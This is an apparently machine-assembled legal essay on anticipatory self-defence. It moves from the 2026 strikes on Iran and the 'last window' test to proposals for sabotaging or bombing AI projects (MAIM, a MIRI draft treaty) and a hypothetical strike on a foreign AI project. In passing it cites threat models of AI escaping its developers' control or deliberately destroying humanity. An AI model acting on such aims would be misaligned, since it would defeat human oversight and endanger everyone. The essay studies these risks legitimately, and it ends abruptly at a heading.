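Finucane's main factual objection concerns the eight months between the two campaigns. Rubinstein wrote that the parties had made no unilateral declarations about an end to hostilities. In Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026), Finucane responds by quoting the administration. Trump announced an "Official END" to the war in June 2025. That October, the State Department listed Iran and Israel among "8 wars in 8 months" that the president had ended. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth had also spoken of "the end of the 12-day war".

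Watkin is right that a ceasefire normally suspends a war without ending it. The Israeli ministry took a similar position in *JUSTICE*, writing that its operation had ended on 24 June 2025 but that Iran "continues to wage armed conflict". But the political boasts, though not legal declarations, show that Rubinstein's account of the record was wrong. He also identified no Iranian attack on either country between the two campaigns, as Finucane points out.

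Rubinstein relied on a test from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that oversees the Geneva Conventions. Under this test, a conflict lasts until nobody can reasonably expect the fighting to resume. That works well for protecting prisoners and civilians, who still need protection during a lull. Rubinstein's evidence that the conflict had continued included all the parties' ongoing planning for more fighting. Using the test to decide whether a state may attack therefore has the strange result that a state could preserve its right to attack by preparing for more fighting.

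Rubinstein's legal authority for skipping a new assessment was one sentence in Brian Egan's 2016 speech. Egan said that once a state has lawfully begun to defend itself against an armed group, it need not reassess imminence before each action as long as hostilities have not ended. Rubinstein extended this from armed groups to states, and from imminence to necessity and proportionality, and both extensions are large. A government can negotiate a ceasefire with Iran and check whether Iran keeps it, which is rarely possible with a scattered terrorist group.

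Finucane adds that an American policy document from the same year said necessity and proportionality do limit force in an ongoing conflict "when force could implicate the rights of other States". A defender could answer that this wording protects bystander countries, not the enemy. But the passage is at least about necessity and proportionality, unlike Egan's sentence.

The argument also causes trouble for the administration under American law, which gives a president 60 days to end hostilities that Congress has not authorised. Lewis and Zengerle (2026) reported in *US legal adviser says Iran war justified by Tehran’s ‘aggression’ over decades* that Rubinstein published his memorandum days before that deadline. If the war had been continuous since June 2025, the 60 days had run out long before.

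Some who supported the argument in 2025 were more doubtful of it in 2026. Shany and Cohen wrote that it had become harder to sustain because Israel had reached ceasefires with Iran in June 2025 and with Hamas that October, and major fighting had stopped or sharply declined on every front. The June strikes had also set back Iran's nuclear program, reducing the threat that had mattered most to their assessment.

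Watkin defended the view that the war was a continuation, but he expected the Greenwood and Gardam approach to attract the most support. Under that approach, the United States must explain why its aims were necessary, and he thought the American case was most open to challenge on this point. Trump had said in 2025 that the nuclear threat was "completely and totally obliterated", and officials later spoke of regime change and surrender. Watkin's version removes the need to show an imminent attack but keeps the necessity requirement, which Rubinstein wanted to drop.

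### The reactions of states

International lawyers mostly called the war unlawful. Schmitt, who had found the legal case for the June 2025 strikes arguable, wrote with two colleagues shortly before the new attack that no similar justification existed. A group of international law experts criticised the war in a letter, and Michael Scharf, president of the American Branch of the International Law Association, called the war unlawful.

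Governments were more divided, and several had changed their tone since June 2025.

| Government | June 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China, Pakistan, Russia | Called Israel's attack unlawful | Condemned the attack |
| Six Gulf states | Called Israel's attack unlawful | Condemned Iran's strikes on them |
| France | Affirmed Israel's right to protect itself | Criticised the operation's legality |
| Germany | Affirmed Israel's right to defend itself | Declined to judge the legality |
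| Britain | Took no clear position on the law | Stayed out, then allowed limited use of its bases |

The Gulf states changed their position because Iran fired missiles at American bases on their territory on the first day. Bahrain, speaking for all six at the Security Council that afternoon, held Iran "fully responsible" for those strikes, according to the United Nations' *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns*. Condemning Iran's strikes did not mean that the six governments now thought the American and Israeli attack lawful. At the same meeting, Colombia's delegate warned against "selective interpretations" of self-defence and denied that any state may attack another to change its government.

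Spain was the first European Union member to object strongly and explicitly to the operation. It also restricted military cooperation with the United States, and Trump threatened to punish it for its legal position. A government that holds to a legal view at some risk to itself gives better evidence of what it believes than one that condemns an old rival. Italy later joined Spain in rejecting the operation's legality.

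Canada and Australia supported the United States within hours. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) quotes their almost identical statements, which endorsed American action to keep Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon but gave no legal reason. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, later called the operation "inconsistent with international law", so his earlier support was not a legal opinion.

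Belgium's foreign minister, Maxime Prévot, said the operation did not comply with the norms of international law but was "justified for global security". German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said this was "not the time to lecture our partners and allies". The Dutch foreign minister said international law was not the only framework for judging the situation.

Shany and Cohen see these statements as a return to the idea that a war can be "illegal but legitimate", which some governments and scholars applied to Kosovo in 1999. They think Iran had lost much of its standing by killing thousands of protesters in January 2026. They also wonder whether states are reviving an older right of self-preservation, under which a threatened state may put its survival above the law. They consider such a right dangerous because any government could abuse it.

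Whichever explanation is right, the mild reactions give little support to the official legal case. Political approval is not opinio juris, the belief that an act is lawful. Prévot, for example, supported the war while saying that it broke the rules. None of the supporters whom Just Security quotes adopted the ongoing-conflict argument or accepted that a window had been closing.

The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 2817 (2026)* on 11 March. It condemned Iran's strikes on the Gulf states and Jordan as a breach of international law but did not mention the American and Israeli campaign, as Verfassungsblog's *Condemning the Counterstrike Without the Cause* (2026) reports. The omission is weak evidence that Council members considered the campaign lawful, because the United States could veto any text criticising it. A government could also consistently believe that both the original attack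 and Iran's strikes on its neighbours were unlawful.

Neither side had changed its position by late 2026. On 13 November Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, argued in a newspaper article that a forecast of danger does not create a right of self-defence. No court had ruled on the operation, according to EconoTimes' *Iran's Araghchi Challenges U.S. Legal Case for Feb. 28 Strikes* (2026).

### The second last window

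If the June 2025 strikes set Iran's program back, they postponed both the date of a possible Iranian attack and the last date for a strike to prevent it. To claim another last window in February 2026, Israel had to show that Iran had rebuilt quickly enough to bring that last date forward again. In August 2025, Israel's Foreign Ministry had written only that the threat was neutralised "for the time being".

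Rubio's explanations imply a later W. Shortly before the war he said that Iran was not enriching uranium. On 2 March he told reporters that Iran would cross a "line of immunity" in about a year to a year and a half, when it would have so many missiles and drones that nobody could act against it. Dunlap quotes this as support for a last-window claim, but on Rubio's figures the window would have stayed open until at least early 2027. That would not satisfy the Chatham House Principles, which rule out force while a state can still safely wait. Rubio could reply that a strike would do more harm with each month of delay, but that would not make this the last chance to act.

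The "line of immunity" also changes what closes the window. At Osirak it was the start-up of a reactor, and in June 2025 it was the concealment of a bomb. Rubio was describing conventional weapons that would make Iran too dangerous to attack. Most states buy weapons partly to deter attack, so if becoming hard to attack makes a state a lawful target, the "last window" argument would apply to almost any enemy that strengthens its defences.

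Rubinstein went further in a footnote, writing that the "last effective opportunity" to stop a nuclear attack by Iran or another "rogue regime" would come before it obtained a nuclear weapon and the ability to use it. That sets W at the moment of acquisition for every such state, whether or not its leaders have decided to attack. Much like the Begin doctrine, it would allow a strike at almost any stage of a program. The United States had taken a narrower view after Osirak. Finucane quotes an American statement from 1981 that the capacity "to injure or even to destroy another State" is not a sufficient basis for defensive force. That statement was broader than Jeane Kirkpatrick's explanation of her vote.

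The footnote is weak evidence of a new American legal position, because Rubinstein said in the main text that his government was not relying on imminence. Lawyers often argue in the alternative, so Israel did not abandon the last-window test by making it a fallback argument. But the United States and Israel, the two governments with the most reason to develop the test, preferred to justify the 2026 war on other grounds.

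The ongoing-conflict argument is easier for governments to make because it depends on past attacks, which they can document, rather than on an enemy's future decisions. But it works only against an enemy that has already attacked, and even a long history of hostility may not be enough. Yehuda Blum pointed out in 1981 that Iraq considered itself still at war with Israel, yet the Osirak raid drew unanimous condemnation. A government that has never fought the state it wants to strike could not use the argument and would have to show that an attack was imminent.

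## Proposals to use force or sabotage against AI projects

Most writing about stopping an AI project by force has the United States and China on opposite sides. The two countries are not at war, so neither could justify a strike on the other's data centres as part of an existing conflict. The attacker would need another legal ground, and few people who have proposed such action offer one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made an early proposal in TIME magazine in 2023. He wanted an international moratorium on advanced AI whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside it broke the limits, as David Abecassis recalls in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). A treaty binds only the states that join it, so a moratorium would not by itself give its members a right to bomb countries outside it.

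### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known version, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025), describes a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, rivals answer any state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with "preventive sabotage". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time, which prepares data for training AI.

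Their concern is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a rival in control of a superintelligence could develop weapons nobody else could match, and that if the rival lost control, the AI itself would threaten everyone. They conclude that states would disable such a project "rather than wait for a rival to weaponize a superintelligence against them". Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND quotes this passage in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

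The urgency comes from the prospect of an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research without humans and each generation builds the next. A small lead could then grow very quickly. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the leader might eventually be able to interfere with its adversaries' AI projects and outmatch them militarily. A state that waited too long would have no effective response.

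This is very close to the reasoning behind the last-window test, but Hendrycks and colleagues were writing about strategy and gave no legal ground for the sabotage. In a legal argument, their word "preventive" would count against them. The comparison with nuclear deterrence does not help the legal case, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while a state following MAIM would act before one.

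The idea depends on states being able to see what their rivals are doing. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that it would be relatively easy to spy on a rival's project and to sabotage it. Training the most advanced models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware in very large data centres that give off a lot of heat. They also thought a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and they urged governments to learn to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only serve ordinary customers.

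Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney complained that it was unclear whether MAIM was a prediction or a recommendation (*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*). The difference matters in law, because predicting that states will sabotage each other does not imply that they may lawfully do so. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, MAIM's proponents plainly make a recommendation, writing that the United States "must make clear" that a rival's destabilizing project "will provoke retaliation". Because the UN Charter's ban on force also covers threats, a policy of threatening military strikes would need a legal basis even before any strike took place.

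### The claim of self-defence

RAND researchers, including Mazarr, criticised the threat of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that this criticism "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, that its project "can be considered an act of war", and that threatening to sabotage it can be a proportionate response.

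They did not cite Article 51 or any other rule of law. Calling a project an act of war does not show that it is an "armed attack", the term the Charter uses. They came closest to a legal argument when they wrote that powerful nations would see a rival with sole access to superintelligence as "an imminent threat to their continued existence". But the imminent event here is the rival's acquisition of a capability. They reasoned that no state could trust another not to use it, much as some defenders of the 2025 strikes argued about Iranian warheads.

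Hendrycks and Khoja concede that "building ASI [artificial superintelligence] is not yet widely viewed as a grave escalation". They expect opinion to change once officials understand the danger, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right about the future, but their concession is evidence against a right under customary law, because such a right exists only if states already accept it.

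### Article XII of the draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is the most developed legal proposal. Scher and colleagues work at MIRI and believe that superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

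The coalition would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and would monitor runs above 10²². It would also require anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep that hardware in a monitored facility.

Article XII covers what parties may do if someone builds superintelligence anyway. Its first paragraph invokes the right of self-defence "under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter" and adds that, given the scale and speed of the threat, self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions". A version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, If Anyone Builds It's *Article XII*, makes the same appeal. The actions can include military strikes, on several conditions:

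- the state must have credible evidence of a project that violates the treaty;
- its action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort;
- it must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council, unless time is short;
- it may not use the action to seize territory or change a government;
- it must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop.

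Other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions or treat it as aggression. The treaty's Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so if either attacked, it would help review its own action.

These conditions are stricter than anything in MAIM, but the trigger for action is very broad. A party may act against a state that is conducting, or "imminently intends to conduct", activities aimed at developing superintelligence. Even the last-window test requires an expected attack, but Scher and colleagues require only imminent research or training, because they treat superintelligence as a threat to everyone, whatever its builder intends.

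The treaty's legal effect would depend on whom a party attacked. Parties would have agreed to Article XII in advance, and a state can consent to foreign force on its own territory, although lawyers dispute whether consent given years earlier still counts if the government objects at the time of the strike. Countries outside the treaty would not have consented, but Scher and colleagues would apply Article XII to them too, and to states that had withdrawn. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' obligations under it override those in any other treaty, so a strike on an outsider would be lawful only if Article 51 already allowed it.

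The Security Council offers a firmer basis because it can act before an attack, and a coalition led by the United States and China would already include two of the five states with a veto. Scher and colleagues mention the Council's powers, but in Article XII an appeal to the Council is only one of the steps a state might try before acting alone.

### The strikes on Iran as a precedent

In their notes on Article XII, Scher and colleagues list cases in which states acted to stop others from developing dangerous technologies, including the June 2025 strikes on Iran. Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts".

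The strikes show that powerful states will sometimes bomb a program they fear, and that such an attack need not lead to a world war. They are a poor precedent for a legal right to carry out such attacks, because many governments and scholars called them unlawful. Scher and colleagues do not mention this dispute, and their list leaves out the 1981 raid on Osirak, which the Security Council unanimously condemned.

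The other cases on the list do not fill the gap:

| Case | Why it does not establish a right of self-defence |
|---|---|
| UN sanctions on Iran | The Security Council imposed them, and they involved no armed attack on Iran |
| Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges | The United States and Israel reportedly made it, but did not publicly claim a legal right to use it |
| Operation Desert Fox, the 1998 bombing of Iraq | The United States and Britain relied on earlier Security Council resolutions |

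Scher and colleagues could answer that they are describing how states behave, since they call states' protective actions "a reality regardless of precedent". But Article XII appeals to "longstanding precedent" for the right of self-defence itself. That phrase is accurate for a state under attack, but not for one that wants to stop another state from developing a technology.

Barnett and Scher (2025) were more careful with the history in an earlier MIRI research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They cited the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyber operations against North Korea's, but noted that past sabotage had typically taken place in wartime. They also wrote that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation from current relations between the United States and China.

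### Whether a rival could see the line being crossed

Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that governments can count a rival's chips and data centres but cannot reliably infer from them how close it is to superintelligence. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which cost far less to develop than leading American models, partly because of better algorithms that satellites would not have revealed. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the model had surprised them.

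Arnold described two possible errors. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack for no reason. Or it might miss a new design and do nothing until it was too late. Each side would know that the other faced the same uncertainty, so each might strike first in case the other was about to.

Abecassis made a related objection in *Refining MAIM*. AI systems speed up AI research a little more with each release, so a state may never be able to say on any given day that fully automated research has begun. A company improving its models' programming skills will also tend to improve their ability to do AI research, whether it means to or not. Even developers have trouble predicting what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign spy agency knows less than they do.

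He also found the plan to demand inspections circular. A state is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage if its rival crosses a line, but it cannot tell whether the rival has crossed that line without inspections.

Hendrycks and Khoja gave two replies. One was that an intelligence recursion is itself a usable line. In a post that Abecassis quotes, Hendrycks described it as thousands of AIs "doing fully automated AI research". Abecassis thought such a process might be over in days or weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that most projections put it at months to years, which would leave time to respond. If it turns out to be faster than that, they would use inspections to enforce an earlier line.

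They also replied that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. Laws that use vague words such as "reasonable" also affect how people behave.

The second reply makes sense as a point about deterrence, but neither comparison applies well to an actual strike. Everyone would notice if a cyberattack shut down the American power grid, whereas an intelligence recursion would happen inside a company's computers. The word "reasonable" works in law because a court can hear both sides before punishing anyone. A government that bombed a data centre would have made the judgement alone and might have destroyed the evidence.

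Abecassis recommended drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. He later helped write the draft treaty, which does something similar. A limit of 10²⁴ operations is arbitrary, as Scher and colleagues more or less acknowledge when they write that nobody knows how much training would be dangerous. But inspectors with access to the chips could check whether a project had exceeded it, and they could not check for "superintelligence" in the same way.

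The limit would not stay useful for long on its own. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, which is below the level the coalition would monitor. This is why they would also restrict research on algorithms. They admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could pursue a new approach to AI, so the limit, which is the treaty's easiest rule to verify, depends on research restrictions that are much harder to verify.

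### Misjudgement and escalation

Even a state that could fully observe a rival's AI project might misjudge its significance. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the first country to build superintelligence would necessarily dominate the rest. Its rivals might be only months behind, steal the model, or still be able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Mazarr expects progress to come in many small steps and unevenly across fields, leaving "no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack".

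In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM conceded that countries would have less reason to sabotage each other if the gap between them were sure to stay small. But the commenter argued that once AI development speeds up, a lead of a few months could become a very large advantage. The case for a strike therefore depends on a forecast of how fast AI will improve, and experts disagree widely about that.

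Critics also doubt that sabotage would work. Abecassis reported that in two series of tabletop exercises, the players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. He had not yet seen this stop AI development, only slow both sides down. He inferred that a state determined to prevent superintelligence would have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would be much more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that MAIM is useful even if it only slows a rival or pushes it towards less risky methods. That is a sensible aim, but adopting it weakens any claim that a particular strike was the last chance to prevent a catastrophe.

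The victim might also retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy, under which the United States might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear retaliation. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would constantly search the other's AI work for signs of danger.

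Hendrycks and Khoja replied that these are dangers of any race to superintelligence. They argue that states would be tempted to attack anyway, and that agreed warnings and inspections would make mistaken attacks less likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) partly supports them, finding that the risk of escalation rises under both a race and deterrence. But it also concludes that deterrence is likely to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep changing what a rival can do, and that states that keep threatening each other may well end up fighting. Barnett and Scher rated the risk of war as high both under mutual sabotage and if the United States raced ahead.

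Some of the critics would rather make AI projects harder to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry resilient enough to deter attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to stay vulnerable, at least for now, because a state that protects its data centres too well may look as if it is preparing to dominate the others. Protection that one government considers prudent could therefore lead a rival to believe that its window to attack is closing.

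### Evidence of what governments believe

All of these proposals come from private authors, most of them AI researchers or strategists, and are not opinio juris unless governments adopt their ideas. The draft treaty would become important evidence if many states signed it, particularly if they accepted Article XII without reservations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

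Hendrycks and Khoja cite no government that has claimed a right to use force against an AI project, and Scher and colleagues list no such claim among their precedents for Article XII. They would have had good reason to cite one, but they were not surveying official statements, so the omission is only weak evidence that no government has made the claim.

The critics' remarks about official attitudes suggest the same conclusion. In April 2025 Abecassis asked why states were not already going beyond export controls and using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress. Wildeford and Delaney wrote that governments regard training AI as normal and legitimate, and missile strikes on data centres as "beyond the pale". In his later essay, Mazarr wrote that American officials believed they were ahead and could stay there, and that most reports described Chinese experts as expecting a gradual competition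 with no approaching moment of defeat. These are second-hand accounts of strategy, and a government can see no need to strike without saying that a strike would be illegal.

An official promise would be more informative about the law. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. Such a promise would be evidence against a right to strike if they made it because they thought the law required it, but if they presented it as a policy to build trust, it would not be evidence either way.

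## Testing a last-window claim against an AI project with no visible milestone

Suppose a company in country N is training ever more capable AI models. Neighbouring country D has never fought N, but its government fears that one of these models will give N a permanent advantage, or that the company will lose control of it. D wants to bomb the company's data centres and tell the Security Council that this was its last chance to act.

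D's lawyers would find little scholarship to rely on. In the closest work, a chapter titled *“Attacking” Big Data*, the American law professors Corn and Jensen (2023) asked whether the United States could lawfully interfere with the data China uses to develop AI. In a summary for the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, they conclude that China's AI development is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack or a use of force, so the United States could not respond in self-defence. They were writing about ordinary strategic competition, and D might argue that a model able to disarm it is a different case.

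D's question is whether it may attack a technology that N is still developing. Most other legal writing on AI and force addresses different questions. Some scholars ask whether a government may let an AI system judge if an attack is coming or how large a response should be. Just Security has analysed Iran's attacks on data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, but only under the rules on how armies fight, leaving aside whether Iran had any right to attack.

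### Whether there is an armed attack to anticipate

If N's army planned to use a model to disable D's power grid or nuclear forces, D could anticipate an armed attack. Many governments accept that a cyberattack can be an armed attack if it is as destructive as a bombing. The model would then be a weapon like any other, and D would have to prove that the plan existed.

A fear of lasting dominance fits the law of self-defence less well. N might become so rich and well armed that D could never again resist it. That would be a grave loss for D, but growing stronger is not an attack. If N later used its power to dictate D's policies, it would break the rule against intervention, which forbids coercing another state in matters that state may decide for itself. A breach of that rule is not necessarily an armed attack, and Corn and Jensen think AI research usually does not breach the rule.

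If the company lost control of its model, the AI itself would cause the harm, and N would be among the victims. D might compare the AI to a terrorist group based in N, since several governments claim a right of self-defence against such groups. But al-Qaeda already had members and plans when the United States attacked it, and the AI that D fears does not exist yet.

The project's ordinary uses also make D's claim harder to support, since the same model might help to design drugs, write software and answer customers' questions. The model also belongs to a company, and international law does not ordinarily treat a company's acts as those of its government. D would have to show that N's government directed the work or would take over the model and attack with it.

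D cannot avoid these difficulties by calling the AI program itself the threat. Lawfare cites an index that had counted, by January 2026, nearly 130 national initiatives in more than 50 countries to build AI free of foreign control. Few of them can be close to matching the most advanced models, but a rule that treated any national AI program as a threatened attack would make more than a quarter of the world's states possible targets.

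In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, Lubin (2025) criticises the law on force for covering only how wars start and how armies fight them, and neglecting the development of military technology in peacetime. He is right that this leaves a gap, but where no rule restricts N's research, N is free to do it, and the ban on force still applies to D.

### Intent, and whether an accident can be an attack

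The last-window test requires D to show that N intends to attack. D could probably find many statements by N's leaders about winning the AI race, but a wish to lead doesn't prove an intent to attack. Corn and Jensen note that China has announced a plan to be the leading AI power by 2030, but they also describe continued dominance in technology as a key part of American policy. If such goals were enough to prove intent, China and the United States could each lawfully strike the other.

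Michael Schmitt's generous treatment of Israel would not help D much either, because he relied on Iran's threats to destroy Israel, and N has made no threats against D.

A company that loses control of its model has not decided to harm anyone. The judges in the Oil Platforms case counted it against the United States that nobody had shown Iran was aiming specifically at American ships. If a mine that a navy laid on purpose may not count as an attack on the ship it damages, a laboratory accident is much less likely to count as one.

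Scher and colleagues describe two ways AI could cause human extinction. AIs might destroy humanity deliberately, for example to stop people from building competitors, or as a side effect of pursuing other goals. Even in the deliberate case, the intent would be the AI's, not N's.

D could instead accuse N of recklessness, with good evidence. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of a 10–25% chance of a civilisation-wide catastrophe. Few governments that claim self-defence can quote such public warnings from the people doing the work. But even a 25% risk is far below the near certainty that Schmitt first required. A government might reasonably find that risk intolerable, but N knowingly running it is different from N deciding to attack.

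Lawyers have discussed a similar problem with geoengineering. A country that sprayed reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet could disrupt the weather elsewhere without intending harm. Martin and Moore, writing in the Harvard International Law Journal in 2025, expect other states to see this as a national security threat and perhaps consider using force. They doubt that the law would prevent "unauthorized use of force". They are mainly predicting how states would behave, and the word "unauthorized" suggests that they do not think states already have a right to attack such a project.

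### Capability that grows by degrees

Schmitt was willing to extend his test to a nuclear weapon that Iran would probably acquire in the near term. A nuclear weapon is at least a definite object, and the IAEA has a figure for how much plutonium is significant, which its head could quote to the Security Council in 1981.

AI has no such agreed quantity. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a deliberately cautious limit. By their figures, training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much computation and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times, and anyone could already download both models. If D treated the proposed limit as the point at which N could attack, it would have to say the same of every country where someone had trained a model with that much computation. If D chose a higher limit, it would have to explain why an attack became possible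 at that level.

Testing what the model can do would be better than measuring its size. For example, D might fear a model that could break into a well-defended military network without human help. People with access could test for that ability, but D has no access. And since N's company would improve its models gradually, D could say before each release that the next model would be the dangerous one.

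### An invented comparison of two programs

Suppose D is watching two programs in N. One is a reactor that N will load with fuel on 1 September, give or take two weeks. Once it is fueled, D could not bomb it without spreading radioactive material. The other is the AI project, which D's analysts expect to reach a feared capability in 12 months, with an 80% range of 3 to 36 months. D assumes that a strike would be useless once N has that capability, because N could copy the model to other sites or use it to defend itself.

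In both cases D can estimate W, the last date for an effective strike, but not A, the date of an attack that may never come.

| | Reactor | AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Event that closes the window | Loading of fuel | Feared capability |
| Best estimate | 1 September | 12 months from now |
| Likely range | 18 August to 15 September | 3 to 36 months from now |
| Width of the range | 4 weeks | 33 months |
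| Could D tell that it had happened? | Probably | Probably not |

These figures are invented, but real forecasts also vary widely. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for AI that can automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033.

In the reactor case, lawyers could argue about whether D should act at the start or the end of the range, but the answer would move the strike by only four weeks, compared with almost three years for the AI project. Suppose the analysts think N has a 10% chance of succeeding before month 3, a 50% chance of succeeding by month 12, and a 10% chance of taking longer than 36 months. Any strike date would then be open to an objection.

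| Date of the strike | Chance that the window has already closed | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Close to zero | D probably has about a year left |
| Month 3 | 10% | D probably has many months left |
| Month 12 | 50% | D is as likely as not to be too late |
| Month 36 | 90% | D is very probably too late |

On one reading of this forecast, D can always make a last-window claim, because it only has to decide how much risk of being late it will accept. If it accepts 10%, it must strike by month 3. If it fears human extinction, it may refuse even 1% and strike this week. The date then depends on how cautious D is, and N could make itself safe only by stopping its research and somehow proving that it had stopped.

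On the other reading, D can never prove its claim. The forecast spreads a 40% chance of success over the nine months from month 3 to month 12, or a little over 4% a month. Even if a spy confirmed at the end of each month that N had not succeeded, the chance of success in the next month would average only about 6%. D would therefore always be likely to have at least one more month. The Chatham House Principles allow force only when any further delay would leave a state unable to defend itself, and D could not show this in any particular month.

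D could answer that a 6% risk each month adds up to slightly more than even odds over a year, so a state that always waits one more month will probably wait too long. This is a serious problem for any government in D's position, but it only supports acting at some point. It does not show that any particular month is the last chance to act.

The same uncertainty could push governments toward a strike or away from one. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash study whether the race could tempt states into war. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* summarizes their work, saying that uncertainty about the technology might make the pressure for preventive action "especially powerful", or might discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger they cannot measure.

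A lawyer's reading depends on which state should bear the risk when the facts are uncertain. D may strike almost whenever it likes if it needs only a reasonable fear, as in Schmitt's treatment of Israel, but it may never strike if it must prove its facts, as the judges held in the Oil Platforms case. Requiring proof has more support in existing law, but the closing window does not decide the matter under either standard.

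Better intelligence could narrow the range. An employee might tell D that a training run will finish in three weeks, which would be almost as precise as a date for fuelling a reactor. But D would still not know what the finished model could do, because even its developers would have to test it to find out.

### Evidence without inspectors

In 1981 the head of the IAEA could tell the Security Council how much fuel Iraq had received and when his inspectors had last checked it. No international agency could give such an account of N's AI project. The company might also use its most advanced models only internally, and other governments could then no longer judge its progress by its releases.

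D could show the Council satellite pictures of data centres, electricity figures and chip purchase records. These would prove that N had a large project, but they would not show how close it was to a dangerous result, as AI Frontiers argued about rivals in general. Barnett and Scher think outsiders can probably see a good deal as long as the best models need many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change.

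Terry Gill wrote at the Lieber Institute that even under the more permissive readings of self-defence, a state would need persuasive evidence that its adversary could launch a serious attack in the foreseeable future and had taken "concrete steps" to prepare one. A new data centre is a concrete step towards better AI, but showing that N is preparing an attack would take other evidence, such as a list of targets, an order from N's government, or a military unit training with the model.

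Kevin Jon Heller asked in Opinio Juris whether a state must show that its enemy will probably acquire the capability, or must meet the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence. By D's own forecast, N's chance of success does not exceed 50% until after month 12. If D had to show that N would succeed within six months, it could not meet even the lower standard today.

### Peaceful alternatives

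D must also show that only force would work. It could start by restricting N's supply of chips. Scher and colleagues point out that training the most advanced models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain. Export controls might not stop a company that already had enough chips or found more efficient methods. But if they slowed N down, they would also delay W, so D could not dismiss them just for being imperfect.

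D could also try to negotiate. Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and assurances between rivals in place of threats to attack. If D is racing to build the same technology, it could offer N a joint halt. Stopping alone might achieve little, since Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. But if D had never offered a joint halt, it would have trouble arguing that it had exhausted diplomacy.

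An agreement would require inspections, which are possible in principle. Scher and colleagues propose finding chips through supply records, power consumption, surprise inspections and whistleblowers, and giving inspectors physical access to the machines. N would have to agree to most of this. D need not attempt something that is bound to fail, but it could blame N for the lack of inspectors only if it had asked for inspections and N had refused.

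Finally, D could prepare to withstand an attack. Frelinger and Mueller recommend that the United States develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whatever course the technology takes. If D could protect its military networks and nuclear forces, N's success would not leave D defenceless, and W might be years later than D had assumed. These defences would do less against an AI that had escaped everyone's control.

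### The case for a wider rule

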